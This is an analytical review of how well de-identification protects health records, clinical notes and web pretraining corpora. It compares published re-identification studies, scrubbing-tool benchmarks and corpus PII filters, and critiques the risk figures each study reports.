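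A program first selected the records that matched each person's age, sex, hospital and, where the file still showed it, home area. In the cut-down Vermont file, each person had at least seven candidate records, and the average was about 1,500. The researchers set aside anyone with more than 200 candidates. For the rest, they read the diagnosis codes and other details to see which records fitted the reported injuries. If a news story described a motorcycle crash and a broken pelvis, for example, one record might stand out among dozens for men of the same age.

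| File | Names matched to one record, as released | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Maine | 69 of 244 (28%) | 8 of 244 (3.3%) |
| Vermont | 16 of 47 (34%) | 5 of 47 (10.6%) |

These matches are unconfirmed, because Yoo and colleagues did not contact the patients. They assumed that the matches were about as accurate as Washington's, which had been checked with eight phone calls. All eight calls confirmed the match, but that result is compatible with a true accuracy of about 70%. The Washington matches also used more precise ages, places and dates than the cut-down files contained. Maine's file covered only patients who were admitted to hospital. Some people in the news were probably treated without being admitted, and a search for one of them could have matched a stranger with similar injuries. The 3.3% and 10.6% are therefore rates of unique matches, and the rates of correct matches may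 be lower.

The Maine file did not meet Safe Harbor either. Yoo and colleagues deleted the codes for towns with fewer than 20,000 people but kept those for seven larger places, including Portland and Bangor. The rule's 20,000 threshold applies only to three-digit ZIP areas. Vermont's groups of ZIP codes were closer to the rule, though some separated a large town from the rest of its three-digit area. Vermont also gave ages in groups, which is stricter than Safe Harbor requires.

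Despite these faults, the experiment tested the effect of diagnosis codes, which the demographic studies left out. Safe Harbor lets a hospital keep all of these codes, and in Vermont they contributed most to narrowing the candidates to one.

### Why the rates are so far apart

| Test | Details matched | Result | Out of | Matches confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeney | Birth year, sex, ZIP area | 0.04% | US population | No attack |
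| Benitez and Malin | Birth year, sex, race | 0.01–0.25% | Each state's population | No attack |
| Kwok and Lafky | Demographics | 0.013% | 15,000 patients | Yes |
| Sweeney and colleagues | Demographics, housing, move-in period | 25% | 32 residents of one community | Yes |
| Yoo and colleagues, Maine | Age, sex, hospital, injuries | 3.3% | 244 people in the news | No |
| Yoo and colleagues, Vermont | Age group, sex, hospital, injuries | 10.6% | 47 people in the news | No |

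The rates rise when attackers use more than demographics, and prescription data show the same pattern. Sweeney estimated in 2003 that linking prescription purchase records to hospital data and then to a voter list could uniquely identify 2.3% of New Yorkers, but only 0.03% of Texans. Those records included the exact date of each purchase, so they did not meet Safe Harbor.

One extra field can also make a large table riskier than a small one. To combine records from several hospitals, research groups often replace each patient's name and birth date with an encrypted code, or token, that shows when two records belong to the same person. Eliazar, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Re-identification risk for common privacy preserving patient matching strategies*, found that people with similar names and the same birth date can share a token, and that an attacker can search a voter list for the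 pattern of ZIP areas where those people live. In their simulations, common tokens shared alongside birth year, sex and three-digit ZIP code exposed under 1% of people in datasets below a million, but 10 to 20% at 250 million. A token made from the full name, birth date and full ZIP code resisted the attack, because almost nobody shared one. Because such tokens come from patient information, a hospital would normally need an expert's approval to include them.

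The attacker's prior knowledge matters just as much. *Informing the Public* (Barth-Jones, 2020) states the usual condition for exact linkage, that a record must be unique both in the table and in the whole population. This is right for a stranger who does not know whether the target is in the table. But suppose a colleague of the beekeeping radiologist knows that she went to a particular hospital last year. Other women of her age in the state no longer matter unless they were patients there too, so her record only has to be unique in the table, and the colleague can link it without a population register.

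That condition is much easier to meet. In Maine's original file, 54% of hospital stays had a unique combination of age, sex, town, hospital and quarter of the year, even without the diagnosis. Safe Harbor would remove the town and the quarter, but a colleague might know the diagnosis.

Finally, the studies use different denominators. Kwok and Lafky divided their two correct matches by all 15,000 patients in the table, while Yoo and colleagues divided theirs by the number of people in the news. If we divide the eight Maine matches by all 105,808 hospital stays, the rate is 0.008%, and the five Vermont matches come to 0.002% of emergency visits. Both rates are lower than Kwok and Lafky's 0.013%, although Yoo and colleagues' results look alarming as a share of people in the news.

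Both calculations are correct, but they describe different risks. Dividing by the whole table gives the share of patients a stranger could name using one source. It is a poor guide to the total risk, because a few newspapers mention only a tiny share of patients, and everyone else is counted as safe even though nobody searched for them. Dividing by the people in the news shows how likely an attacker is to find a record when he already knows about the hospital visit, which is closer to what a patient might fear from an employer or a neighbour. But people get into the news because of crashes, fires and assaults, which leave distinctive injuries, and someone admitted with pneumonia would be harder to pick out.

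An attacker cares about a third denominator, the number of matches he believes he has made. Kwok and Lafky's team was right about 2 of its 20 matches, and the attackers in Atchison Village were right about 8 of 11. A list that is 10% correct has little value to a blackmailer, but one that is 73% correct might well have some, and it could also harm the people it names wrongly.

All these rates apply only if someone tries to re-identify patients. The overall risk to a patient is the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance that it succeeds, and El Emam and colleagues note that people commonly assume poor odds discourage attempts. *Global healthcare fairness* describes a literature search that found few reports of people publicly re-identified from open health data. This is some evidence that attacks are rare, but patients seldom know that such files exist, so they could hardly trace a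 lost job or a refused loan back to one. Yoo and colleagues add that many states make buyers promise not to re-identify anyone, which discourages researchers from reporting weaknesses and may not stop a company that profits from linking the data.

### The regulator's reply

Deven McGraw, then deputy director for health information privacy at OCR, answered the critics in Health Data Management's *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards*. She said the rule never aimed for zero risk, and that people who call de-identification a failure because some risk remains misunderstand its purpose. The standard, she said, is that the recipient has no reasonable likelihood of re-identifying the data. She added that most of the well-known attacks were on data that had not met HIPAA's standards, which is consistent with El Emam's review.

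Barth-Jones makes a similar argument. He starts from Sweeney's 0.04%, allows for people who are not registered to vote, and estimates the risk from a voter list attack at about 1 in 3,500. He compares this to the chance of being affected by a lightning strike, and points out that nobody gives up seat belts because they sometimes fail. The comparison is reasonable for a stranger with a voter list, but it does not cover a colleague who knows about the hospital visit, or a table with housing details from a named village.

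Sweeney replied in the same article that the only test of Safe Harbor she had seen examined the demographic linkage that Safe Harbor was designed to prevent. She also asked why, if the method was so strong, HHS did not use it to publish its own data.

McGraw is right that a single re-identification does not show the rule has failed. But a rate of 25% is hard to describe as "no reasonable likelihood", even if it comes from one small community with an unusually good register. Both sides can cite these experiments in their favour because there is no numerical limit on the risk, and no rule about whether to count every patient in the table or only those an attacker already knows something about.

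## Two attacks on scrubbed clinical notes

Two research groups tested how well scrubbing protects clinical notes and reached opposite conclusions. Jiang, Liu and colleagues at New York University argue in *Paradox of De-identification* (2026) that perfect de-identification of clinical notes is technically impossible. Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg found in *The Text Beside the Image* (2026) that attackers recovered very little once thirteen detection programs had replaced the names. In a newsletter article with the same title, Maier (2026) writes that, with enough detectors, replacing the identifiers in clinical text "has become very safe".

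The two groups gave their attackers different information and judged success by different yardsticks, which explains most of the disagreement.

### The paths that scrubbing leaves open

Jiang and colleagues describe the problem with a causal graph, in which an arrow from A to B means that changing A would change B. A patient's identity (*I*) affects three kinds of fact: sensitive details such as birth date and ZIP code (*S*), medical facts (*M*), and other details such as a hobby (*N*). The doctor's note (*X*) draws on all three.

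Perfect scrubbing removes the arrow from *S* to *X*. But the scrubbed note, *X′*, still has two connections to the deleted details, and both run through the patient:

medical path: *X′* ← *M* ← *I* → *S*

non-sensitive path: *X′* ← *N* ← *I* → *S*

Their example is a patient who is pregnant and loves dressage. The pregnancy shows that she is an adult woman, and dressage, an expensive equestrian sport, suggests a wealthy neighbourhood. An attacker can therefore narrow down her birth date and ZIP code even after software has deleted both. The beekeeping radiologist's job helps in a similar way because it suggests a high income.

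Jiang and colleagues call this a paradox because researchers want the notes for the same medical content that forms one of the paths. If illnesses and hobbies vary with where people live, some information must get through, as the graph implies. But the graph cannot show how much, and a real connection can be too weak to help an attacker.

To measure the connection, they trained a model to predict which borough of New York a patient lived in. They scored it by AUC, roughly the chance that the model ranks a patient from a given borough above a patient from elsewhere. Random guessing scores 50 and a perfect model 100. The model scored 58.57 with the diagnosis alone, 78.35 with the scrubbed note, and 82.78 with the original note.

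So a diagnosis alone reveals a little about where someone lives, and a scrubbed note reveals almost as much about this as the original does. The small gap between 78.35 and 82.78 shows only that names and numbers add little to a guess about boroughs. Jiang and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the vast majority of the re-identification risk comes from content that people consider safe to share. The original note can contain the patient's name, so an attacker who has it may not need to guess a borough.

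### From predictions to a person

Jiang and colleagues then tried to pick out individual patients. They collected 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a large hospital system, and scrubbed them with Philter, a free program from the University of California, San Francisco. They used 80% of the patients for training and kept 10%, about 17,000 people, for the final test.

The attack has two stages. In the first, the attacker trains a separate copy of BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict each of six attributes from a scrubbed note:

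| Attribute | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Sex | 2 |
| Borough, or outside the city | 6 |
| Year of the note | 10 |
| Month of the note | 12 |
| Income of the ZIP area, above or below the median | 2 |
| Insurance, public or private | 2 |

In the second stage, the attacker searches a database of named patients for everyone who fits the predictions, then picks one of them at random. He can also hedge by keeping, for example, the two likeliest boroughs. This makes it more likely that the group includes the right patient, but it also makes the group larger. The success rate is

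chance of re-identification = chance that the group includes the patient × 1 / group size

For example, if the right patient is in the group 10% of the time and the group has 30 people, the rate is 0.1 × 1/30, or about 0.33%. Jiang and colleagues tried every possible amount of hedging on each attribute, and the best rate was 0.34%, or about one patient in 294. An attacker who ignored the notes and always guessed the most common values reached at most 0.0091%, so reading the notes made the attacker 37 times as likely to succeed.

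### What the 0.34% depends on

This attack assumes that the attacker can train on notes from the same hospital that are already labelled with the correct attributes, and that his database contains every patient he might be looking for. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge both assumptions, but reply that 1,000 labelled notes were enough to beat random guessing on all six attributes, and that voter lists and stolen records could supply the data. But a voter list does not record anyone's insurance or the month of a hospital visit. To run the attack as they describe it, the attacker would need something close to the hospital's own patient register.

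Safe Harbor also does not protect three of the six attributes: sex, year and type of insurance. The models recovered sex more than 99.7% of the time, presumably from words such as "she". Knowing the sex halves the candidates, and the year cuts them to about a tenth if the notes are spread evenly over the decade. In notes that still state their year, these two facts would therefore give a twentyfold gain, out of the 37-fold total, without any inference about deleted details.

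The rate also depends on how many patients are in the database. We can estimate that number from the guessing rate. Suppose the database has *N* patients, 55% of them women, and the attacker always guesses "woman". He has the right group 55% of the time and then chooses among 0.55*N* people:

0.55 × 1 / (0.55*N*) = 1/*N*

This is the same as picking at random from the whole database, so a guessing rate of 0.0091% corresponds to about 11,000 patients. That is fairly close to the roughly 17,000 patients in the test set and far below the full 170,283, so the attacker was apparently choosing among the test patients only. The reported rate is the highest of many settings, which would make the estimate of 11,000 too low. If the attacker had searched all the patients in the study, each group would have been at least ten times larger, and the success rate would have dropped to about 0.03% or less.

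Jiang and colleagues nevertheless apply the 0.34% to the 278 million Americans who live in cities, and conclude that accepting this risk would expose over 800,000 people. That would be true only if an attacker had a separate short list for each group of patients and knew which list each note belonged to. A single national list could not produce that many correct matches. The six attributes have 2 × 6 × 10 × 12 × 2 × 2 = 5,760 combinations. Even if the attacker predicted all six perfectly, he would have to pick at random among the *n* people who share a combination. Each of them has a 1/*n* chance of being matched correctly, so he can expect one correct match per combination, however large *n* is, and at most 5,760 in total.

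A smaller estimate has the same problem. Jiang and colleagues calculate that about 170 people could be re-identified in a dataset the size of MIMIC-IV, a widely used collection of hospital records with about 51,000 patients. Correcting for the longer list would lower this to roughly 40 to 60.

But the list could realistically be short. Hospitals that share notes often say where the notes come from, and a small clinic may have fewer than 11,000 patients, which would raise the rate. The attack also ignores much of the information in a note. If a note mentions eleven beehives, the attacker uses that detail only to improve his guess about the patient's borough or income, then picks at random from the matching group. Jiang and colleagues call the 0.34% a conservative lower bound for this reason, and point out that a newer model with web access could do better. The random pick does make the estimate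 conservative, but the assumptions about the patient list and the labelled notes do not.

The attacker would also get wrong matches, as Kwok and Lafky did in their test, with about 293 wrong names for each correct one.

### How many identifiers the software misses

No scrubbing program removes every listed identifier, although the causal graph assumes complete removal. Researchers measure these programs by recall, the share of identifiers that the program finds, and precision, the share of flagged passages that are identifiers. Both measures require a gold standard, a set of notes in which people have marked the identifiers.

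Philter combines search patterns for things like phone numbers, lists of known names, lists of safe words, and software that labels parts of speech. In *Protected Health Information filter (Philter)*, Norgeot, Muenzen and colleagues (2020) tested it on 2,000 notes from UCSF and reported a recall of 99.46%. Philter missed only six words from patients' names, all from one patient with a very long name. On a public set of notes from elsewhere, its recall was 99.92%. Names are hard to separate from ordinary text because more than 16,000 of the names in US census and social security data are also English words or medical terms.

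Other researchers have found that results vary much more between hospitals and types of note. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) compares several free programs with Burkin's own, which combines search patterns, a model trained on clinical notes and a general language model. He tested them on short nursing notes from intensive care and on discharge summaries whose scrubbed details he had replaced with invented ones.

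| Program | Nursing notes: recall | Precision | Discharge summaries: recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philter | 91.5% | 6.7% | 99.4% | 72.5% |
| Stanford/Penn model | 96.1% | 63.6% | 73.8% | 98.3% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 32.9% | 59.2% | 28.8% | 96.4% |
| Burkin's most thorough version | 98.9% | 54.3% | 95.3% | 95.9% |

On the nursing notes, Philter missed about one identifier in twelve, and about 14 of every 15 passages it flagged were ordinary text. Its result on the discharge summaries was excellent by Burkin's measure, which counted an identifier as found if the program flagged any part of it. Philter flagged only 83% of the characters in those identifiers, so it may have left parts of names in the text.

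The comparison somewhat favours Burkin's program, because he refined it on other notes from the same two collections and ran the other programs unmodified. The Stanford/Penn model's recall on the discharge summaries is low almost entirely because it missed names that he had put into gaps of unknown type. It found 99.3% of the other identifiers.

Recall can also fall when scrubbing software is used at a new hospital. In *TIDE 2.0*, Posada, Datta and Desai (2026) tested Stanford's software on notes from Stanford and from another institution. Recall fell from 88% at Stanford to 77% at the other institution, and recall for hospital names fell from 79% to 39%. These figures count an identifier as found only if the software gave it the right category and nearly the right boundaries. The software covered 99% of the identifying characters at Stanford and 95% at the other institution.

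Posada and colleagues also removed occupations from the second gold standard because Safe Harbor does not list them, so a program could score 100% on it while leaving "radiologist" in every note.

### When the answer key has the same gaps

A recall figure is only as accurate as the reference annotations used to calculate it. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, found that people and software can miss the same identifiers. They asked several language models to remove the eighteen HIPAA categories of identifiers from 100 notes from children's cancer care at Texas Children's Hospital. Trained annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers in those notes.

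The best of these models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, missed 211 identifiers, 61 of which were local terms, such as "TCH" for the hospital or the name of a building. When Palacios and colleagues described these kinds of terms in the instructions, the model found 48 of the 61. They wrote those instructions after studying the model's mistakes on the same notes, so the improvement might be smaller on other notes.

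The language models also removed 414 items that the annotators had not marked, and the scoring counted all of them as errors. An expert reviewed 49 of these items and judged all 49 to be real identifiers. Palacios and colleagues then marked every occurrence of the confirmed terms in the ten notes with the most disagreement, which added 227 identifiers. Sonnet 4.6's recall on these ten notes under the original instructions fell from 97.2% to 84.7%, although only the answer key had changed.

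They chose the ten notes because the disagreement was greatest there, so a typical note would show a smaller drop. Also, most of the added terms were names of places within the hospital, which are much less dangerous than a patient's name. "TCH" reveals nothing new if everyone knows the notes come from Texas Children's, but the name of a particular clinic or campus can reveal roughly where a patient lives.

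This matters for the New York result because Jiang and colleagues do not report how many identifiers Philter missed in their notes. NYU Langone has three locations, and if Philter left the abbreviation for a Brooklyn clinic in place, BERT could have learned to predict "Brooklyn" from it. Some of the 78.35 would then come from poor scrubbing rather than from the medical and non-sensitive paths in the graph. The score for the diagnosis alone, 58.57, is less likely to have this problem, but it is also much closer to chance.

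### Thirteen detectors at Erlangen

Maier and colleagues tried to miss fewer identifiers by running thirteen detection programs and replacing any passage that at least one of them flagged. The programs included search rules, models trained on clinical notes and several language models. They tested this method on 400 German discharge letters from cardiology, 1,268 court judgments, a mixed collection of news and other text, and 58,636 emails from the energy company Enron.

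Together, the thirteen programs missed only one of the 2,800 mentions of a person in the discharge letters. But 9.5% of the letters still contained at least one identifier that the programs were meant to replace. Maier and colleagues argue that a hospital should look at the share of letters with a missed identifier as well as recall, because it releases whole letters and one missed name can be enough to identify someone.

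They then attacked the scrubbed text. In the main attack, a program builds a profile of each person from the words around each mention of them. Given a mention in another document, it ranks everyone in the collection by how well their profiles match it. The researchers could run this attack only on the emails and the letters, because it needs people who appear in several documents under a known identity.

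| Text | Correct person ranked first: original text | Scrubbed text | Scrubbed, trained attacker | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 71.98% | 0.93% | 3.94% | 0.03% |
| Discharge letters | 2.73% | 0% | 0.71% | 0.48% |

Scrubbing worked on the emails. Before scrubbing, the attacker picked the right person out of 3,697 almost three-quarters of the time. Afterwards, he was right less than 1% of the time, or about 4% if he first trained on labelled examples of other people.

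The result for the letters is much less informative, because the attack hardly worked on them even before scrubbing. More than half of the people appeared in only one letter, so the program had no other letter to build a profile from. Discharge letters also use much the same words around each person mentioned. The trained attacker's 0.71% amounts to one correct answer in 138 attempts. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that these near-zero figures reflect the letters more than the protection, which makes the letters poor evidence that clinical text is very safe.

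### Were missed names the main leak?

Maier and colleagues also tried to decode the replacement names by frequency. If a common surname always becomes the same invented name, that invented name should be common too, and an attacker could match it against a public list of name frequencies. This matching recovered nobody in any of the four collections. The only names the attacker got right were still in the text because the detectors had missed them.

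The results for the emails were similar. When Maier and colleagues required at least two detectors to agree before replacing anything, recall for people's names fell from 99.1% to 83.1%. The number of names left in the text rose from 152 to 1,816, and correct linkage rose from 0.93% to 5.09%. Maier and colleagues conclude that the leaks come from identifiers the software missed, and they advise hospitals to focus on recall.

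This is good advice, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of names. The thirteen detectors also altered 38% of the ordinary words in the emails, and requiring two detectors to agree must have left more of those words in place too. They could include a job, a city or the subject of a project, which also help to tell people apart. So linkage may have risen partly because more of these words survived, and not only because more names did.

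Another result suggests that names are only part of the explanation. When all the detectors had to agree, they replaced only 4% of the names in the emails. Linkage still reached only 25.51%, though we might expect it to return to about 72%. Maier and colleagues do not explain the difference. Much of the linkage may have depended on a few names that every detector recognises.

Over-scrubbing also makes clinical notes less useful to researchers. In the discharge letters, the thirteen detectors altered about 13% of the ordinary text. A program that extracts the names of medicines scored 0.371 on the original letters and 0.346 when any single detector could trigger the replacement of a passage. That loss is small, but the program did not perform very well even on the original letters.

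### Placeholders and surrogates

Software can replace an identifier it finds with a placeholder such as [NAME] or with a surrogate such as an invented name. Surrogates help hide the identifiers that the software misses. Suppose it finds "Daniel" and "Peter Marsh" in the radiologist's note but misses "Helen". "Helen" is obviously a real name if the other two have become placeholders, but a reader cannot easily tell that it is real if they have become invented names. *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers* (2025) cites evidence that surrogates keep human readers from spotting about 70% of the identifiers left in clinical text.

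The same paper describes a weakness in the usual method, which always gives a person the same surrogate. Suppose Helen Marsh becomes "Carol Finch" in forty notes, but the software misses her real name once in one of them. An attacker who realises the two names belong to the same woman can attach the real name to all forty notes. Varying the surrogate would prevent this, but then researchers could not follow a patient from one note to the next.

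TIDE 2.0 keeps the surrogates consistent but derives them from a secret key, so the hospital has no list of real and invented names for someone to steal. It also moves all of a patient's dates by the same number of days, between 3 and 180, which preserves the time between visits. If the hospital issues a second release under a new key, nobody can use the surrogates to connect it to the first. Posada and colleagues checked on invented data that these functions worked, but did not try to re-identify anyone.

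Maier and colleagues compared the two kinds of replacement. They gave a language model a scrubbed document and ten names, and asked which person a marked passage referred to. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. On the court judgments, the model was right 11% of the time with surrogates and 34% with placeholders. On the news and other text, the figures were 29% and 63%.

Their explanation is that the model had seen many of these public documents during training, so it could still recall who a document was about when it saw a placeholder, but a false name pointed it to the wrong person. If that is right, the model's memory served as the auxiliary data. But an attacker who knows about the surrogates can replace each one with [PERSON]. When Maier and colleagues did this, they got exactly the placeholder version of every judgment and news document. Surrogates therefore give extra protection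 only against an attacker who does not think to replace them.

On the discharge letters, the model did no better than chance with either kind. This was almost inevitable, because the real names had been removed before Maier and colleagues received the letters, and they inserted the names used in the experiment themselves. No training text or public register could have connected those names to the patients.

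The software leaves unflagged details unchanged, whichever replacement it uses. Whether it replaces the radiologist's name with [NAME] or "Carol Finch", the detail that she keeps eleven beehives stays in the text.

### How far the two results agree

The two groups' main results look very different, partly because Jiang and colleagues compare their attack with random guessing, while Maier and colleagues emphasise the drop from results on the original text. The results are similar when both are compared with random guessing.

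| Attack on scrubbed text | Random guess | Success rate | Times better than guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, clinical notes | 0.0091% | 0.34% | 37 |
| Maier and colleagues, emails | 0.027% | 0.93% | 34 |
| Maier and colleagues, emails, trained attacker | 0.027% | 3.94% | 146 |
| Maier and colleagues, discharge letters, trained attacker | 0.48% | 0.71% | 1.5 |

By this measure, the trained attack in the reassuring study was about four times as effective as the attack in the alarming one. The comparison is rough because emails differ from clinical notes, and because the New York attacker searched for a patient in a database while the Erlangen attacker matched mentions within one collection. Both groups found that scrubbed text still carries some information about who it describes, but that most attempts to use that information fail.

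The two groups also agree more than it seems about what scrubbing can do. Jiang and colleagues do not dispute that removing nearly all the names makes linkage much harder, as Maier and colleagues show. Their own result is that the remaining text can predict where someone lives, which Maier and colleagues did not test. Better detectors would remove any clinic names that helped predict the borough in New York, but they would not remove the connection between a diagnosis and a neighbourhood unless they also deleted the diagnosis.

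The claims that go beyond the experiments are harder to reconcile. Jiang and colleagues have no good basis for a national figure of 800,000, and Maier's "very safe" rests on letters that were almost impossible to link in the first place. *TIDE 2.0* describes its method more cautiously, as reducing but not eliminating the risk. A review, *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* (2025), finds the remaining risk "challenging to quantify" and considers it alongside other protections, such as secure environments that control who can use the notes.

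Neither group tried the attack that would worry the radiologist most, a search for press reports of her father's death, which a person or a language model with web search could do. The New York attacker would use her job to guess her income and insurance, then choose at random among the patients who fit. The Erlangen attacker would compare the words around her name with other documents in the same collection. Maier and colleagues used no outside source about individuals, only a list of how common names are. They also left all dates in the text and acknowledge that dates can help re-identify people.

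Many notes reveal much less than hers, so an average over 17,000 patients can be low even if a few of them are easy to find. To measure the risk to those few, researchers would have to scrub real notes with the best detectors, search outside sources for the rare details that remain, and have the hospital check the names they find.

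## How web text is scrubbed before pretraining

Most builders of pretraining corpora search web pages for two to five kinds of identifier that have a recognisable format, such as email addresses, and leave people's names in place.

### What corpus builders remove

The best evidence comes from projects that publish their text or explain how they prepared it. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-trillion-token corpus made mainly at the Allen Institute for AI. Its builders dropped any web page with more than five email addresses, IP addresses and phone numbers in total, and replaced those on the remaining pages with labels. A later version, Dolma 3, was used to train the Olmo 3 models. In its main account of the web pages, *Olmo 3* (2025) lists filters for spam, adult content, length, repetition and language, but none for personal information. The builders did screen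 their PDF documents for personal information, using a different method.

FineWeb, a popular collection of English web pages, uses a program called DataTrove. The program replaces email addresses and public IP addresses with dummy values, according to *GlotCC* (2024), which describes a corpus of minority languages cleaned the same way. *Apertus* (2025), which describes a Swiss model, reports also replacing IBANs (international bank account numbers) but leaving mathematics and code untouched because too many harmless strings there look like identifiers.

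Two German projects have longer lists of identifiers. *The German Commons* (2025) describes 154 billion tokens of openly licensed text with six kinds of identifier replaced. In *From Data to Device* (2026), Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues replaced four kinds before training ELMOD, a small German and English model for phones. Soldaini and colleagues had described this step as part of a model's training two years earlier, though Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues believed they were the first to do so.

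For two older corpora, the table below relies on *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* by Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026). They found millions of email addresses still in the Pile, a corpus of 383 billion tokens. They also report that the builders of ROOTS, the corpus behind the multilingual BLOOM models, used an early version of the paper's filters.

| Corpus | Identifiers sought | Tool | Action | Names | HIPAA categories covered |
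|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile (2020) | None apparent | None apparent | None apparent | Kept | 0 |
| ROOTS (2022) | Emails, phone numbers and similar strings | Patterns | Filtered | Kept | At least 2 |
| Dolma 1.6 (2024) | Emails, IP addresses, phone numbers | Patterns | Labels, or page dropped | Kept | 3 |
| FineWeb (2024) | Emails, public IP addresses | Patterns | Dummy values | Kept | 2 |
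| Apertus (2025) | Emails, IP addresses, IBANs | Patterns | Labels | Kept | 3 |
| German Commons (2025) | Emails, phone numbers, IP addresses, credit cards, IBANs, URLs | Patterns and Presidio | Generic values | Kept | 5 |
| Dolma 3, web pages (2025) | None listed | None listed | None listed | Kept | 0 |
| Dolma 3, PDFs (2025) | Government IDs, logins, private facts about a named person | Language models | Document dropped | Kept in published work | No fixed list |
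| ELMOD (2026) | Emails, phone numbers, IBANs, credit cards | Patterns, run through Presidio | Labels | Kept | 3 |

A filter for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses covers three of the eighteen HIPAA categories, or four if it also catches fax numbers, which have the same format as phone numbers. The longest list in the table covers five. Names, exact dates and small geographic areas, the first three categories in the HIPAA rule, stay in the web text. None of the lists for web pages includes social security numbers either, although a pattern could match their fixed format.

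The comparison is slightly unfair to corpus builders because these pages were already public, while a hospital note is private until the hospital releases it. Many of the names on the pages also belong to politicians, authors and athletes.

The table also leaves out the companies behind the most widely used chatbots. Soldaini and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the makers of GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Claude disclosed little or nothing about their training data, not even its size. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) also notes that companies often keep their training data secret. A company may scrub its data more or less thoroughly than anyone in the table, but outsiders cannot check without access to the data.

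### How a pattern finds an identifier

Most of these filters use regular expressions, patterns that describe the shape of a string. The software marks every stretch of text that fits the pattern. A simple pattern for an email address is a run of letters, digits or dots, followed by the @ sign, a domain name, a dot and at least two more letters. A pattern for American phone numbers looks for ten digits, optionally separated by brackets, hyphens or spaces.

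Because the software checks only the shape of the text, it misses an email address written as "helen at example dot org" and wrongly marks many other numbers as phone numbers. Subramani and colleagues give the example of 2147483647, the largest value a common integer type can hold in a computer program. Its first three digits are also a Dallas area code.

They added rules to reduce such errors. Their software checks that an area code exists, ignores obvious dummy numbers such as 123-456-7890, and looks for nearby signs that the digits are a part number or a book's ISBN. They ran it on the whole Pile, checked 250 detections of each type by hand, and used the results to estimate how many of the remaining detections were real.

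| Identifier | Detections in the Pile | Expected to be real | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 16,389,977 | 12,623,478 | 77% |
| IP addresses | 7,801,628 | 4,411,309 | 57% |
| Phone numbers | 1,275,862 | 278,332 | 22% |
| Phone numbers with +1 | 172,326 | 28,987 | 17% |

A filter that replaced every detection in the third row would remove about 278,000 phone numbers and damage almost a million other numbers. GlotCC leaves phone numbers in place for this reason, but Soldaini and colleagues removed them from Dolma because they considered them detectable with high precision. That precision now looks doubtful. Subramani and colleagues report that Dolma's filter used an older set of detectors, and when they tested that set on the Pile, almost none of its phone matches were real.

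The estimates are based on small samples and measure only precision. They don't include identifiers the software missed, since counting those would have required people to read whole documents. The Pile could therefore contain many more identifiers than the table suggests.

In Dolma, Soldaini and colleagues replaced identifiers on only 0.02% of web pages and dropped another 0.001%, which is surprisingly few. If Dolma's web pages had contained email addresses at the same rate as the Pile, they would have had about 75 million. But 0.02% of 3.7 billion pages is about 750,000 pages, with at most five identifiers each, or under 4 million identifiers in total. The Pile includes a lot of text from sources other than web pages, which may contain more addresses. Dolma's filters may also have removed some contact details, because they deleted paragraphs that did not end in punctuation, and contact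 details often stand on a line of their own.

Soldaini and colleagues trained test models on text with the identifiers deleted and on text with labels in their place, and found that neither of these small changes affected performance.

### Why slower detectors are rare and names stay

Patterns cannot find names, which have no fixed shape. Presidio, a free program from Microsoft, combines patterns with a trained model that uses the surrounding words to decide whether "Marsh" is a person or a wetland. It is much slower than patterns alone. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) timed both on 100 invented résumés averaging 523 characters. Patterns took 0.20 milliseconds per résumé and Presidio took 37.59.

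At those speeds, one processor core would need about five months with patterns, or 83 years with Presidio, to process the 36.5 terabytes of web text left in Dolma 3 after its builders removed duplicates. Soldaini and colleagues call Presidio impractical for a corpus of Dolma's size, and Subramani and colleagues call it infeasibly slow. But a large company could afford a thousand cores, which could do the 83 years of work in a month.

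I suspect that builders also see little benefit in the extra work. Subramani and colleagues say that tools like Presidio do only slightly better than patterns on identifiers such as email addresses. Their main advantage is in finding names. In the résumé test, patterns missed only the names of the 100 referees, and Presidio found them all, though this was an easy test because the referees shared only five different names. A builder who wants to keep names therefore has little reason to use a detector that finds them.

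One reason to keep names is that a model needs them to learn who wrote a novel or governed a state. Detectors also make mistakes. In the résumé test, Yashwant and colleagues had to stop theirs from treating the "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a tool for preparing the data used after pretraining, replaces names with invented ones because a label such as [PERSON] disrupts the document. But if software replaced William Weld's name with an invented one throughout a pretraining corpus, the model would learn that somebody else had been governor of Massachusetts.

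Dolma 3's builders filtered their PDFs more selectively. They used a language model, Gemma 3, to check the first page of each document for sensitive identifiers or private information connected to a particular person. A smaller version of Gemma identified the document type from the first 5,000 characters. The builders then kept types meant for the public, such as conference papers with the authors' names and employers, and dropped types such as bank statements. This removed 4.9% of the PDFs and left 148 million.

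Unlike a pattern, this method takes context into account, but it cannot detect private details that appear only on page nine. The builders used it on 156 million PDFs, compared with 9.7 billion web pages. It would probably not have removed a forum post, because people write forum posts for the public to read.

### What an audit of CommonPool found

DataComp CommonPool is a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images used to train models that connect images with text. Its builders took the images and captions from web archives of 2014 to 2022. They ran face-detection software on the images, and the download program blurs the detected faces unless the user turns blurring off. The builders did not remove email addresses, social security numbers or similar strings from the captions.

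In April 2025, Hong and colleagues downloaded the smallest version, a random sample of 12.8 million images and captions. About a fifth of the images were no longer available, but their captions were still in the collection. They used software to read text in the images, then searched that text and the captions with Presidio and keywords. Many matches were false, so they inspected flagged items by hand and counted only those they could confirm.

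They found credit cards with security codes, driving licences, passports and social security numbers. They also found children's birth certificates, and a picture of an unconscious child in hospital, captioned with the child's full name and condition.

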